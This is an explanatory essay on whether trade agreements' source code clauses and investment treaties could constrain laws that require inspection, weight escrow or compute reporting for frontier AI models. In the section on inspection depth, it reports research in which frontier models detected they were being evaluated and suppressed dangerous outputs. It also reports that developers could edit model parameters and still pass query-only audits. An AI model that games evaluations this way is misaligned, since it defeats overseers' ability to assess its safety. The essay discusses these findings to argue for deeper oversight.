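# Could trade and investment treaties block mandatory safety inspection of frontier AI?

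## What would an inspection mandate require, and what can a treaty do to it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models and keep many of the details private. Governments that worry about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of human control have begun to want to examine the models more closely. An *inspection mandate* is a law that requires developers to open their models to inspectors, deposit a copy with a custodian, or report how much computing power they use.

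Many of the same governments have signed treaties that limit what they may ask of foreign companies. Trade agreements set rules for how each state treats the others' goods, services and firms. Since the 2010s, some have included a *source code clause*, a promise not to demand source code from the other parties' companies. Investment treaties protect foreign-owned businesses and let their owners claim compensation from the state. Negotiators wrote nearly all of these treaties before anyone had proposed inspecting a frontier model.

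In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Union signed a statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing before deployment, by evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks". The statement is not binding, but three of the signatory countries, Australia, Canada and Singapore, also belong to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact with a source code clause.

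### What each mandate hands over

Under a model-access mandate, inspectors examine the model without moving it, usually on the developer's own machines. The inspectors may be civil servants or state-approved private auditors. They take away knowledge of how the model behaves and, if their access is deep enough, how it works inside and how the company trained it.

Weight escrow would require a developer to deposit a model's weights with a custodian, who would release them, or let a regulator examine them, only under set conditions such as a serious incident. The idea comes from software licensing, where a customer who depends on a program may insist that the vendor deposit the source code with a third party in case the vendor goes bankrupt. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them, suitable software and enough chips can run the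 model without the developer. A copy of the weights is therefore close to a copy of the product, minus any safeguards the company runs on its own servers. If the weights are encrypted, a custodian cannot use them without the key, so the effect of escrow depends largely on who holds the key.

Compute reporting requires a company to give the state figures such as the number of arithmetic operations in a training run or the number of chips in a cluster. Regulators like compute as a measure because it roughly tracks capability and is hard to hide at scale. This appears to be the mildest of the mandates, but without checks the state has only the company's word for the figures, and checking them can also require access to the data centre.

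In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two jobs, confirming that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the developer claims and that there are no undeclared ones. Their options include security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, power sensors, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. They look for methods that protect models, data and code from theft, and they concede that many of the technical ones are unbuilt or have not been seriously stress-tested. They write about agreements between states, but a national regulator that wanted to verify a compute report would face much the same choice of tools. A quarterly compute figure and a network tap are very different demands on a foreign company, even if a statute calls both "reporting".

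### How deep inspectors want to go

Inspectors can have different degrees of access to a model. With *black-box access*, the most limited kind, an inspector sends the model questions and reads the answers, as any customer could. The developer might go further and supply a version without the usual refusals, or the probabilities behind each answer. *White-box access* lets the inspector examine the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer), and often retrain the model to see what changes. Access can also extend to the training code, the training data, internal records and the staff.

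One reason to inspect more than a model's answers is that models can game tests. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reports research from OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator Apollo Research in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated and suppressed dangerous outputs. Good answers from such a model are weak evidence of safety. An inspector who can read its activations has at least a second line of evidence, though the methods for reading them are immature. Developers could also tamper with a model. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, studied small predictive models of the kind used for credit scoring. They found that a developer could edit a model's parameters to reverse a chosen decision and still pass a query-only audit, but that an auditor with the training data and code would catch the edit.

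A third argument concerns the company more than the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a model that has not been released can still cause harm through theft or careless internal use, and that no test of the public product will reveal this. They want auditors to examine model internals, training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and to interview staff. They define four levels of audit assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

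The same paper partly answers the companies' fear of leaks. The most sensitive material can stay on site, open only to part of the audit team under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system can summarise it so that no person outside the company reads the original. Brundage and his co-authors are writing about private auditors rather than government inspectors. That distinction matters less than it seems for the treaty question, because the state would still be compelling the company to admit the auditor.

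The strength of the case for deep access matters because several treaty exceptions depend on whether a lighter measure would have served the same purpose. The case against relying on black-box testing alone looks strong, but the case for handing over a full copy of the weights is much weaker, because auditors can in principle do nearly everything they want with the weights on the developer's own premises.

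### What the law requires now

The European Union has the most developed powers. Its AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models and places heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Act legally requires a provider whose model meets that threshold to notify the European Commission within two weeks and to include the compute used in training in its technical documentation.

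Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. To do this, the Commission may request access through a programming interface or by other technical means. The article explicitly mentions source code but not weights. Mills says the Office can also access weights and hosting infrastructure, which is a plausible reading of "other technical means", but no court has tested it.

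Under Article 92, the Office may evaluate a model only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This is an investigative power rather than *ex ante inspection*, meaning inspection before release or on a schedule, without suspicion of a breach. It may still apply to models that have not been released. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model the company never releases to the public may still fall under the Act.

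These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed the requests publicly on 1 September, and *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. Ten days later, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

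So far the Commission has mostly requested information. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedures, proposed in October, under which each of six investigative steps would restart the limitation period for fines, up to a cap of ten years, and companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

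American law is also binding, but it requires much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York enacted a broadly similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Neither law requires a company to give inspectors access to its models or to hand over weights.

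Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that a September 2026 federal bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to a full inspection mandate because it would require developers to join a federal evaluation programme and supply code, training data and weights on request before deployment. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on large training runs and computing clusters, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

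The White House has since preferred voluntary agreement to mandatory rules. On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the President on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits are to be independent, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the companies' terms as "police yourselves". The administration also has a framework for reviewing frontier models, which ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked it to publish.

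A voluntary accord gives treaty partners few grounds for a challenge, though it may give them some. In 1988 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), held that Japan's informal guidance to its chipmakers counted as a government measure because the incentives behind it worked much like a legal order. "Voluntary" commitments could be treated the same way if there were enough pressure behind them.

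The most notable proposals outside Europe and the United States are in Australia. Mills describes proposed legislation there that would require independent evaluations of frontier AI companies and rapid notice of incidents. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, record that an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill was introduced in September. Neither was law when they wrote. Binding inspection powers over frontier models therefore exist mainly in the EU, while some American states have binding transparency duties. Neither the EU nor those states require weight escrow.

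### Two treaty systems

Trade agreements bind states to one another, and only states can enforce them. The largest system is the WTO, with 166 members. Regional agreements such as the CPTPP and the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) add commitments, including the source code clauses. If a foreign developer believes that an inspection law breaks a trade agreement, it has to persuade its own government to bring the case. That government may decline, for example because it wants something else from the regulating country or is planning an inspection law of its own.

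Investment treaties lack this filter. More than 2,500 are in force, most of them between two states. The typical treaty lets a qualifying foreign investor take the host state directly to arbitration, a process called *investor-state dispute settlement* (ISDS). Whether a particular company or shareholder qualifies is a separate question, and many pairs of countries have no such treaty. Where one does apply, the investor doesn't need anyone's permission to sue and is less likely to be deterred by diplomatic embarrassment.

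A state that loses a trade dispute must change its law, but if it does so within the period allowed, it generally pays nothing for the harm already done. An investment award, by contrast, compensates the investor for past loss, and the state still owes the money if it changes the law afterwards.

### Four things "block" can mean

**Invalidation** means that a court strikes down the inspection law or refuses to apply it. A trade panel cannot do this. It can find that the law breaches the agreement and recommend that the state bring it into line, but the law stays in force until the legislature or a domestic court acts. Whether a domestic court will act on a treaty depends on the country. Dutch courts can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision precise enough to apply without further legislation. The EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1990s that companies normally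 cannot rely on WTO rules to challenge EU legislation, and the EU's recent trade agreements tend to rule out such challenges expressly.

The United States limits the use of trade agreements in its own courts more tightly, with one exception. Under the act that implements the USMCA, a provision of the agreement that conflicts with federal law has no effect. No private person may sue, or defend a suit, on the ground that a federal or state measure breaches the agreement. But the federal government may sue a state to have its law declared invalid on that ground. A Canadian developer therefore could not use the USMCA against California's AI law in an American court, but the Justice Department could. Such a suit would be unusual, but it has become more plausible since President Trump ordered the department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

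**Retaliation.** If a state loses a trade case and keeps its law, the winner may be allowed to withdraw trade benefits equal in value to those it lost, usually by raising tariffs. How much this hurts depends on who retaliates. The United States lost a WTO case over its restrictions on online gambling in 2005, and arbitrators later allowed Antigua and Barbuda, a country of fewer than 100,000 people, to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The United States kept its restrictions. In 2015, arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate by a combined total of about $1 billion a year over American rules on labelling the origin of meat, and Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within two weeks.

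A state that loses a WTO dispute can stall the ruling by appealing it. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. While an appeal is pending, members cannot adopt the panel's report or authorise retaliation. Indonesia appealed in this way in 2022 after losing a case the EU brought against its ban on nickel ore exports. More than fifty members, including the EU, Canada, Australia and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead. The United States, home to most of the developers that a foreign mandate would affect, has not joined them. USMCA panels have no appeal stage, so a government cannot stall their rulings this way.

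None of this stops a state from retaliating on its own authority. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative to impose tariffs after conducting its own investigation. The EU changed its rules in 2021 so that it can respond when an opponent's appeal leaves a dispute unresolved. A broken appeal system may thus protect a regulating country from lawful retaliation but not from unlawful retaliation.

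An investment tribunal that rules against a state orders it to pay damages. It does not normally order the state to repeal its law, so the inspections can continue. Unlike a trade ruling, the award can be enforced in national courts. More than 150 states have agreed to enforce the money owed as if their own courts had ordered it, under the convention of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a World Bank body that administers many of these cases. An investor can therefore seek to seize the losing state's commercial assets abroad. In effect, the state can keep its law if it pays, but it learns the amount only at the end of the case.

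**Deterrence.** The government passes a weaker law, or none, because it fears one of the other outcomes. This is usually called *regulatory chill*. It can happen without a ruling or even a good legal argument, as long as officials find the threat credible or too expensive to test. It is also the hardest of the four outcomes to observe, because a bill that a ministry quietly drops leaves little evidence.

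### Country A and Developer F

A hypothetical law in Country A helps show how treaty rules apply to inspection mandates. The law covers every developer, domestic or foreign, that trains a model above a set compute threshold and offers it in the country. The developer must give Country A's inspectors white-box access to the model for 30 days before release, deposit an encrypted copy of the weights with a custodian in the country, and report its compute use every quarter.

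Developer F is a foreign company above the threshold. It trains its models at home, where the parent company owns the weights and code. It sells access to the models in Country A through a local subsidiary. Suppose F's home state has two treaties with Country A, a trade agreement with a source code clause and an investment treaty.

Country A's law is tougher than anything the EU has. It requires inspection before every release, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, while an inspection under Article 92 needs a reason. The escrow requirement has no counterpart in EU law, and it puts a copy of F's most valuable asset in a foreign jurisdiction. The law doesn't specify who keeps the decryption key, what inspectors may write down, or what happens to the copy when F withdraws the model from sale. Those gaps are realistic for a first draft, and F's lawyers would start with them.

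## Do bans on demanding source code cover model weights, training code and test access?

Source code is a program as people write and read it. Trade negotiators began to protect it in the 2010s, after India and China had each told foreign suppliers to hand over their code for security reasons.

### Where the clauses came from

India's Department of Telecommunications feared that foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, would use their network equipment to spy. An early version of its rules required Indian operators to make foreign manufacturers transfer the technology behind all critical equipment and software to Indian firms within three years, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2010). On 28 July 2010 the department amended the operators' licences to require that manufacturers allow regular security inspections and deposit their source code in escrow. Under the new terms,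 a security breach could cost an operator 500 million rupees (about $11 million) plus the full value of the contract.

American, European and Japanese trade groups protested. Equipment makers feared that the escrow and technology transfer requirements would lead to theft of their intellectual property, according to *India Scraps Telecom Rules Opposed By U.S., But Some Questions Remain*. Kelley Drye's *India's New Telecom Regulations* reports that the prime minister then asked the department to consider international best practice instead of escrow. India dropped both requirements in 2011.

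China's banking regulator tried something similar. It issued general guidance on 3 September 2014, then detailed guidelines with a source code filing rule on 26 December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015). The rule applied to certain products, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, and each bank had to raise its share of "secure and controllable" technology to at least 75% by 2019. The US Trade Representative criticised the rules in a review summarised in Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015). American officials also asked at the WTO what "controllable" meant, and Japan and the EU shared their concerns, according to AJOT's *US questions China at WTO on banking technology restrictions*. In a notice dated 13 April 2015, China suspended the guidelines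 pending revision and further input from stakeholders, according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*.

Both governments backed down without a ruling, and neither had signed a source code clause that anyone could have used against it. India's rules also look much like the AI mandates governments are now considering, since they combined a security motive with inspection and escrow.

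The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), the CPTPP's predecessor, became public in November 2015 with a source code clause in its electronic commerce chapter. Lawyers at the Software Freedom Law Center, writing in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015), traced the wording to a Japanese proposal in a leaked draft of another agreement. They thought the clause was a late addition, aimed at a problem that did not exist and that nobody could foresee. That seems too dismissive, because China had suspended its filing rule only seven months earlier.

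The official purpose of the source code clause is to prevent *forced technology transfer*, the practice of making foreign firms give up valuable knowledge in return for market access. Australia's foreign ministry told exporters that they would not have to hand over valuable source code when importing or distributing software in a TPP country (DFAT, *Chapter Summary*, 2016). Irion (*Algorithms Off-limits*, 2022) observes that the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States put the clause in agreements with one another although nobody accuses them of the practice. She thinks they want to set a standard for later talks with other countries. Jones, Collins and colleagues (*AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, 2024) add that the governments that do force disclosure have not signed treaties containing the clause.

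The United States left the TPP in 2017, and the remaining eleven countries kept the clause when they signed the CPTPP in 2018. The later USMCA has a broader version. In July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA in its current form, but the agreement remains in force and the parties will review it annually, according to ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026).

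### The promise, element by element

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP forbids a party to "require the transfer of, or access to, source code" of software that a person of another party owns. The ban applies where the party makes transfer or access "a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software, or of a product containing it, in its territory. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, which appears in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), uses nearly the same words but also covers algorithms. The EU's clauses look similar, but their ban is not limited to demands made as a condition of market access.

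| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 | EU-UK agreement, Article 207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Source code | Source code and any algorithm expressed in it | Source code |
| Which software | Mass-market only, and not if used for critical infrastructure | Any | Any |
| Must the demand be a condition of import, distribution, sale or use? | Yes | Yes | No |

A state violates the clause only if it requires the code. The clause doesn't cover a developer that volunteers its code to a government institute, although heavy official pressure might amount to a requirement, as it did in the 1988 case about Japan's chipmakers. A law that fines a company for refusing but leaves its product on sale is harder to classify. A panel would probably treat a large enough fine as a condition of sale, because otherwise any state could avoid the clause by replacing a ban with a fine.

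*Transfer* means that a copy changes hands, but *access* is wider. An engineer who reads code on the developer's own computer and leaves with nothing has still had access to it, so the ban still covers mandatory on-site inspection under a nondisclosure agreement, even though that arrangement reduces the risk of leaks. Canada's official explanations of the two agreements, in the Canada Gazette's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020) and an earlier issue of the Canada Gazette (2020), paraphrase both clauses as bans on requiring "disclosure". That word is arguably narrower, but one party's summary does not change the text. The clauses also don't specify who must receive the code, so they cover a duty to show it to a private auditor.

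Ownership of the code matters because most frontier developers are American and the United States is not in the CPTPP. If Australia or Singapore demanded source code owned by a Californian parent company, Article 14.17 would not apply. It might apply if a subsidiary in a CPTPP country owned the code, since the treaty counts "an enterprise of a Party" as a protected person. The USMCA protects American developers, but only against Canada and Mexico, and a separate 2019 agreement protects them against Japan. The EU, which has the strongest inspection powers, has agreed source code clauses with partners including Japan and the United Kingdom but not with the United States, so these clauses do not help an American company against the AI Act.

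The CPTPP and the USMCA also require a link to the market, since they protect the source code of software that a company wants to import, distribute, sell or use in the regulating country. A law that makes inspection a condition of release clearly meets this requirement. The link is less clear when the model runs on servers abroad and customers reach it over the internet, because no copy of the software crosses the border. A panel would probably find that those customers use the software in their own country, since both chapters cover measures that affect "trade by electronic means". It would be much harder to argue that the clause covers a law aimed at models that a company keeps entirely for its own use abroad.

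Under the CPTPP, the software must also be *mass-market*, which the treaty does not define. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to seems to qualify. A model that a developer builds for one client, or offers only to vetted security researchers, probably does not. The exclusion for critical infrastructure is hard to apply to general-purpose models, since a bank or power company may use the same model as the general public. If one such customer were enough to trigger the exclusion, the CPTPP clause would protect hardly any leading model. A panel might instead apply the exclusion only to the version that the bank or power company uses.

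Because of these limits, the CPTPP clause would also have been of little use against the Indian and Chinese rules. Core telecom equipment and banking systems are seldom mass-market products, and many governments regard both as critical infrastructure.

### Are weights source code?

None of these treaties defines "source code of software". A panel would therefore apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which requires it to give a term its ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

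A language model needs both *inference code* and weights to produce meaningful output. Programmers write the inference code, a fairly compact program that sets out which calculations the computer performs and in what order. The program loads the weights, a file of many billions of numbers, and uses them in those calculations.

Jones and her co-authors make the broadest case for coverage. They say that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code, and that people often call machine learning models "code" because they count as instructions that a computer can compile and execute. They therefore think one might reasonably read the clauses to include algorithms, training data, datasets and related components. Model weights would fit easily into that list.

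Some programmers' usage supports treating model weights as source code. The GNU General Public License, a widely used free software licence, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Developers usually modify a finished model's behaviour by training its weights further, without changing the inference code.

The meaning of a treaty term can also expand as technology changes. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's promise to open its market for distributing sound recordings covered music sold over the internet, although China had argued that it had only agreed to physical products such as CDs. Developer F's home state could similarly argue that weights are the current form of software.

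The most persuasive argument that the bans cover weights is probably the one based on their purpose. If the parties wanted to stop governments from forcing foreign companies to hand over their most valuable technology, it would be odd to protect the inference code, much of which follows published designs, but not the weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

The ordinary meaning of "source code" counts against reading these bans to cover model weights. Irion starts from a dictionary definition of source code as a program in a source language, and adds that a computer must convert it into machine-readable object code before running it. Jones and colleagues themselves explain the term as instructions that a programmer supplies. Weights don't fit these definitions well, because nobody writes them or can read them as one reads a program.

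The form of model weights is a better reason to exclude them from the definition of source code than the absence of a human author, which is not enough on its own. Irion argues that machine-generated code is still source code, and this must be right, because otherwise a company would lose protection whenever an AI system wrote its programs. But machine-generated Python consists of statements in a programming language, whereas a weight file is a table of numbers. If weights resemble any part of traditional software, it is the object code that source code is compiled into.

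The context also supports a narrow reading of "source code". The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, protects computer programs "in source or object code", so trade negotiators knew both terms when they wrote the newer clauses and chose only the first. The USMCA also contains a broader rule. Its annex on communications products that use cryptography stops governments from demanding a manufacturer's "proprietary information", as the Canada Gazette explains. The parties could have used that phrase in Article 19.16 if they had wanted it to cover every valuable secret in software.

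People who write about AI audits also tend to separate weights from code. Jones and colleagues list weights, activations and gradients as the inner workings that an auditor may need, and put code in another category with documentation and data. The American bill that would require developers to supply "code, training data and weights" lists all three, which would be unnecessary if "code" included the other two.

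The 2009 ruling helps F's home state less than it first appears to. The Appellate Body extended the term "sound recording" to a new way of delivering the same thing, since a downloaded song is still a sound recording. Weights are a different thing from source code, and they existed long before these treaties, since neural networks had weights in the 1950s. A treaty's purpose helps a panel choose among the meanings its words can have, and "source code" does not comfortably include weights.

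The USMCA's reference to algorithms changes little, because the clause protects only an algorithm expressed in the source code, and a model's weights sit in a separate file. This limit applies even if a trained model counts as an algorithm, which the agreement defines as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or obtaining a result. A model could fit that definition, since it performs the same chain of calculations each time it runs. Irion doubts that the reference is decisive even for ordinary algorithms, because an algorithm written out in source code is already part of the source code.

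Model weights are therefore probably outside the clauses, but not clearly enough for a government to rely on that reading. No trade panel appears to have interpreted a source code clause, and some serious experts favour a wide reading that would cover weights. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* from ICPA, a trade-compliance association, lists an interpretation or side letter on "source code and model weights" among the possible results of the current review, which suggests that practitioners do not regard the point as settled.

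### Training code, interfaces, data and test results

Training code is source code on any definition, because it is written in ordinary programming languages, so it falls within the ban in the EU's clauses. It also contains much of what a rival would want to know.

The source code clauses in the CPTPP and the USMCA, however, may not cover training code. They forbid a state from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling or using that program, or a product that contains it. A developer that sells access to a chatbot is not selling its training software, and the finished model does not contain that software. If the developer trains its models at home, it does not use the training software in the regulating country either. That changes if it trains them in the regulating country, because the state would then be demanding the source code of a program used on its territory.

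This reading follows the text closely, but it oddly gives inference code more protection than training code, which is more sensitive. A panel that considered the clause's purpose might resist this reading, for example by treating the model and the software that produced it as a single product. That interpretation seems strained, though less so than classifying weights as source code.

A regulator that requests a written description of a training method is less likely to breach a source code ban than one that requests the code. Irion excludes an algorithm that is still a concept and has not been written in a programming language. Similarly, under a footnote in the digital trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Ukraine, "source code" includes an algorithm embedded in the code but not the same algorithm in any other form, such as prose.

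Application programming interfaces (APIs) have caused the most alarm. An API lets one program send requests to another and receive answers, and even a black-box test usually needs one. Irion argues that developers write APIs in source code, so source code clauses protect APIs from government demands for access. She concludes that a law giving vetted researchers API access to a large platform's systems would be inconsistent with such a clause unless an exception applied. Jones and colleagues, who include Irion, also worry that the clauses could be read this way and want future treaties to exclude APIs explicitly.

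Their concern seems overstated. The software behind an API consists of source code, but someone who sends it a question and reads the reply sees none of that code. If using an interface counted as access to its source code, every customer of an AI company would already have that access. Irion has a better point about laws that oblige companies to publish or standardise their interfaces. The declarations that tell outside programmers how to call a function are lines of code, and a law that required a company to reveal unpublished ones could fall within the clause. An inspector who only wants to test a model needs an account, some documentation and perhaps a version of the model without its usual refusals, none of which is source code.

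Training data is further from source code than weights are. It is the text, images and other material a model learns from, and a computer does not execute it as a program. Jones and colleagues include it in their broad reading because the term "source code" is vague, but they do not explain how a collection of web pages could be source code. The scripts that collect and filter the data are source code, and a regulator that asks for a dataset "and all associated tools" would be asking for those scripts too.

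Evaluation results, whether scores, transcripts or a written report, are clearly outside the promise. The programs that run the evaluations have source code, but companies usually don't sell these programs, so the CPTPP and the USMCA would not protect them, just as they would not protect training code. A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. A person writes it in plain English to tell the model what to do, so it is closer to "instructions that a programmer supplies" than the weights are, though most people would still hesitate to call it source code.

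### Country A's law

Country A requires developers to give white-box access to their models before release, place the weights in escrow and report their compute use. Developer F's parent company owns the code and the weights and is based in a country that has a treaty with A, so F passes the ownership test. The answers below do not consider the exceptions within the clauses or the separate carve-outs for public procurement and for information that governments collect.

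Requiring the compute reports does not break the promise, because the number of operations in a training run is a fact about how F used its machines, not source code. If Country A checked the figures by reading the software that assigns work to chips in F's data centres, it would be demanding source code. But F does not sell that software in Country A, so only an EU-type clause, which applies whether or not the software is sold there, would protect the code.

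The access requirement is a condition of release, and F sells to the public, so both the market test and the CPTPP's mass-market limit are probably satisfied. The outcome then depends largely on what the inspectors examine. If F gives them a tool that displays weights and activations and lets them retrain a copy of the model, they may not see any source code. But if they insist on working directly in F's systems, they will almost certainly see the inference code, and Country A will have required access to it. Reading the training code would breach an EU-type clause but might not breach the other two, because F trains its models in its home country.

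Escrow of the weights alone is probably outside the promise, because weights are a poor fit for the term "source code". But a regulator can do little with a weight file without the program that runs it. Standard software may be enough for a model with a published design. A proprietary model needs F's own inference code, and Country A's officials would soon want to add that code to the deposit. They could ask for a compiled version, which is object code and arguably unprotected. If they asked for the source code itself, encrypting it would not help, because the clauses forbid compulsory transfer as well as compulsory access, and F would still have to hand over a copy even if the custodian could not read it.

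## Which inspections do the source code clauses themselves allow?

Most source code clauses list some demands for source code that a state may still make, so a state that demands it has not necessarily broken its commitment. These lists have grown since negotiators wrote the TPP's in 2015. Hsu (2025), in *Source code provisions and evolving exceptions in economic agreements*, examines that growth alongside the rise of generative AI, which governments want both to regulate and to promote.

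The table compares the main texts. *Conformity assessment bodies* are organisations, often private firms, that check whether a product meets set requirements.

| Agreement | Can a regulator see the code? | Can it do so before release, without suspicion? | Can private assessors do the work? | What secrecy must the state guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | No, it can only order changes | No | No | Safeguards, in patent cases only |
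| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Yes | Disputed, because the inspection must be "specific" | Not mentioned | Safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |
| US-Japan (2019), Article 17 | Yes | Disputed, for the same reason | Not mentioned | Safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |
| EU-Japan, Article 8.73 | Only in competition and intellectual property cases | No | No | None stated |
| EU-UK, Article 207 | Yes, mainly under laws on the safety of users online | Yes, under such a law | Not mentioned | Safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |
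| UK-Singapore, Article 8.61-K | Yes | Yes, including to monitor compliance with standards | Yes, conformity assessment bodies | Safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |
| UK-Ukraine, Article 132-P | Yes | Yes | Yes, designated conformity assessment bodies | Prevention of unauthorised disclosure |
| EU-New Zealand and EU-Singapore | Yes | Yes, expressly | Yes, conformity assessment bodies | Safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |

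The EU's agreement with Japan has no exception for product regulators, so an AI inspector would have to rely on the treaty-wide exceptions for public policy and security. The EU's newer agreements with New Zealand and Singapore let regulators see source code before or after a product goes on sale, to check that it complies with the law.

Article 207 of the EU-UK agreement is harder to apply to frontier AI. It allows demands under laws "related to the protection of public safety with regard to users online", which sounds like social media regulation. A law about chatbots that encourage self-harm would fit. A law about models that help someone build a biological weapon would protect the public, but mostly people who do not use the model. The words "related to" could support a broad reading, but less so for an unreleased model, which has no users yet.

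### Ordering changes without seeing the code

Under an exception in the CPTPP, a state may require a company to modify its source code so that the software complies with the law. The state may not look at the code to decide what needs changing or to check the changes, so a regulator would have to judge the result by running the program. The exception adds little for language models, because developers correct them mainly through further training, which a state can order without any exception.

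Writing in Intellectual Property Watch, lawyers at the Software Freedom Law Center read the exclusions more broadly. They called them "rule-swallowing" and included among them any disclosure that a company must make to comply with existing law. The paragraph they were summarising does not support this, because it refers only to modification. They also cited a footnote in the financial services chapter that, on their reading, lets a state demand source code from companies entering its card payment market. If they are right about the footnote, it weakens their case, since it suggests that the negotiators wrote disclosure powers explicitly when they wanted them.

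This text may give investigators more freedom than inspectors, because it bans only demands tied to market access. If a regulator suspects a breach and orders a company to produce its code, as it might order emails, that order is not obviously a condition of selling anything. A panel would also hesitate to find that eleven governments had implicitly given up ordinary search powers over each other's software companies. This argument would fail if the regulator sent the same order to every developer with a new model. It also fails for a law like Country A's, which bars a company from selling until inspectors have finished.

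### What counts as a "specific" inspection?

The USMCA lets a regulatory body require a company to make source code available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Jones and colleagues report the criticism that this wording gives selected public bodies access case by case and leaves no room for ex ante oversight like that in the EU's AI Act. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a legal scholar, argued in Policy Options in May 2026 that Canadian regulators can see code only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. He compared the clause to a trade agreement that would stop Health Canada from inspecting how companies make drugs.

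His paraphrase of the exception mentions investigations and judicial proceedings but omits "inspection" and "examination", the two words that help a safety regulator most. Regulators commonly inspect and examine companies without suspecting wrongdoing. American bank regulators, for example, fully examine most banks on site every 12 to 18 months. If the exception applied only after a complaint, "inspection" and "examination" would add very little to "investigation" and "enforcement action".

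"Specific" ordinarily means particular or identified, not prompted by suspicion. An inspection of one named model, by a named regulator, between fixed dates and for a stated purpose, is specific in that sense even if the law requires one before every release. Canada's official explanation of the agreement, published in the Canada Gazette, repeats the treaty's list and mentions no need for a complaint or a suspected breach.

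The critics still have a serious argument from the structure of the article. Its first paragraph bans governments from requiring access to source code as a condition of sale, which is what a compulsory inspection before release does. If the second paragraph allows every such inspection, a government could restore most of what the first paragraph forbids by calling its demand an inspection. China's banking regulator, for instance, could have called its source code filing rule an inspection. The exception also uses the verb "preserve", which suggests that it covers evidence for a particular case.

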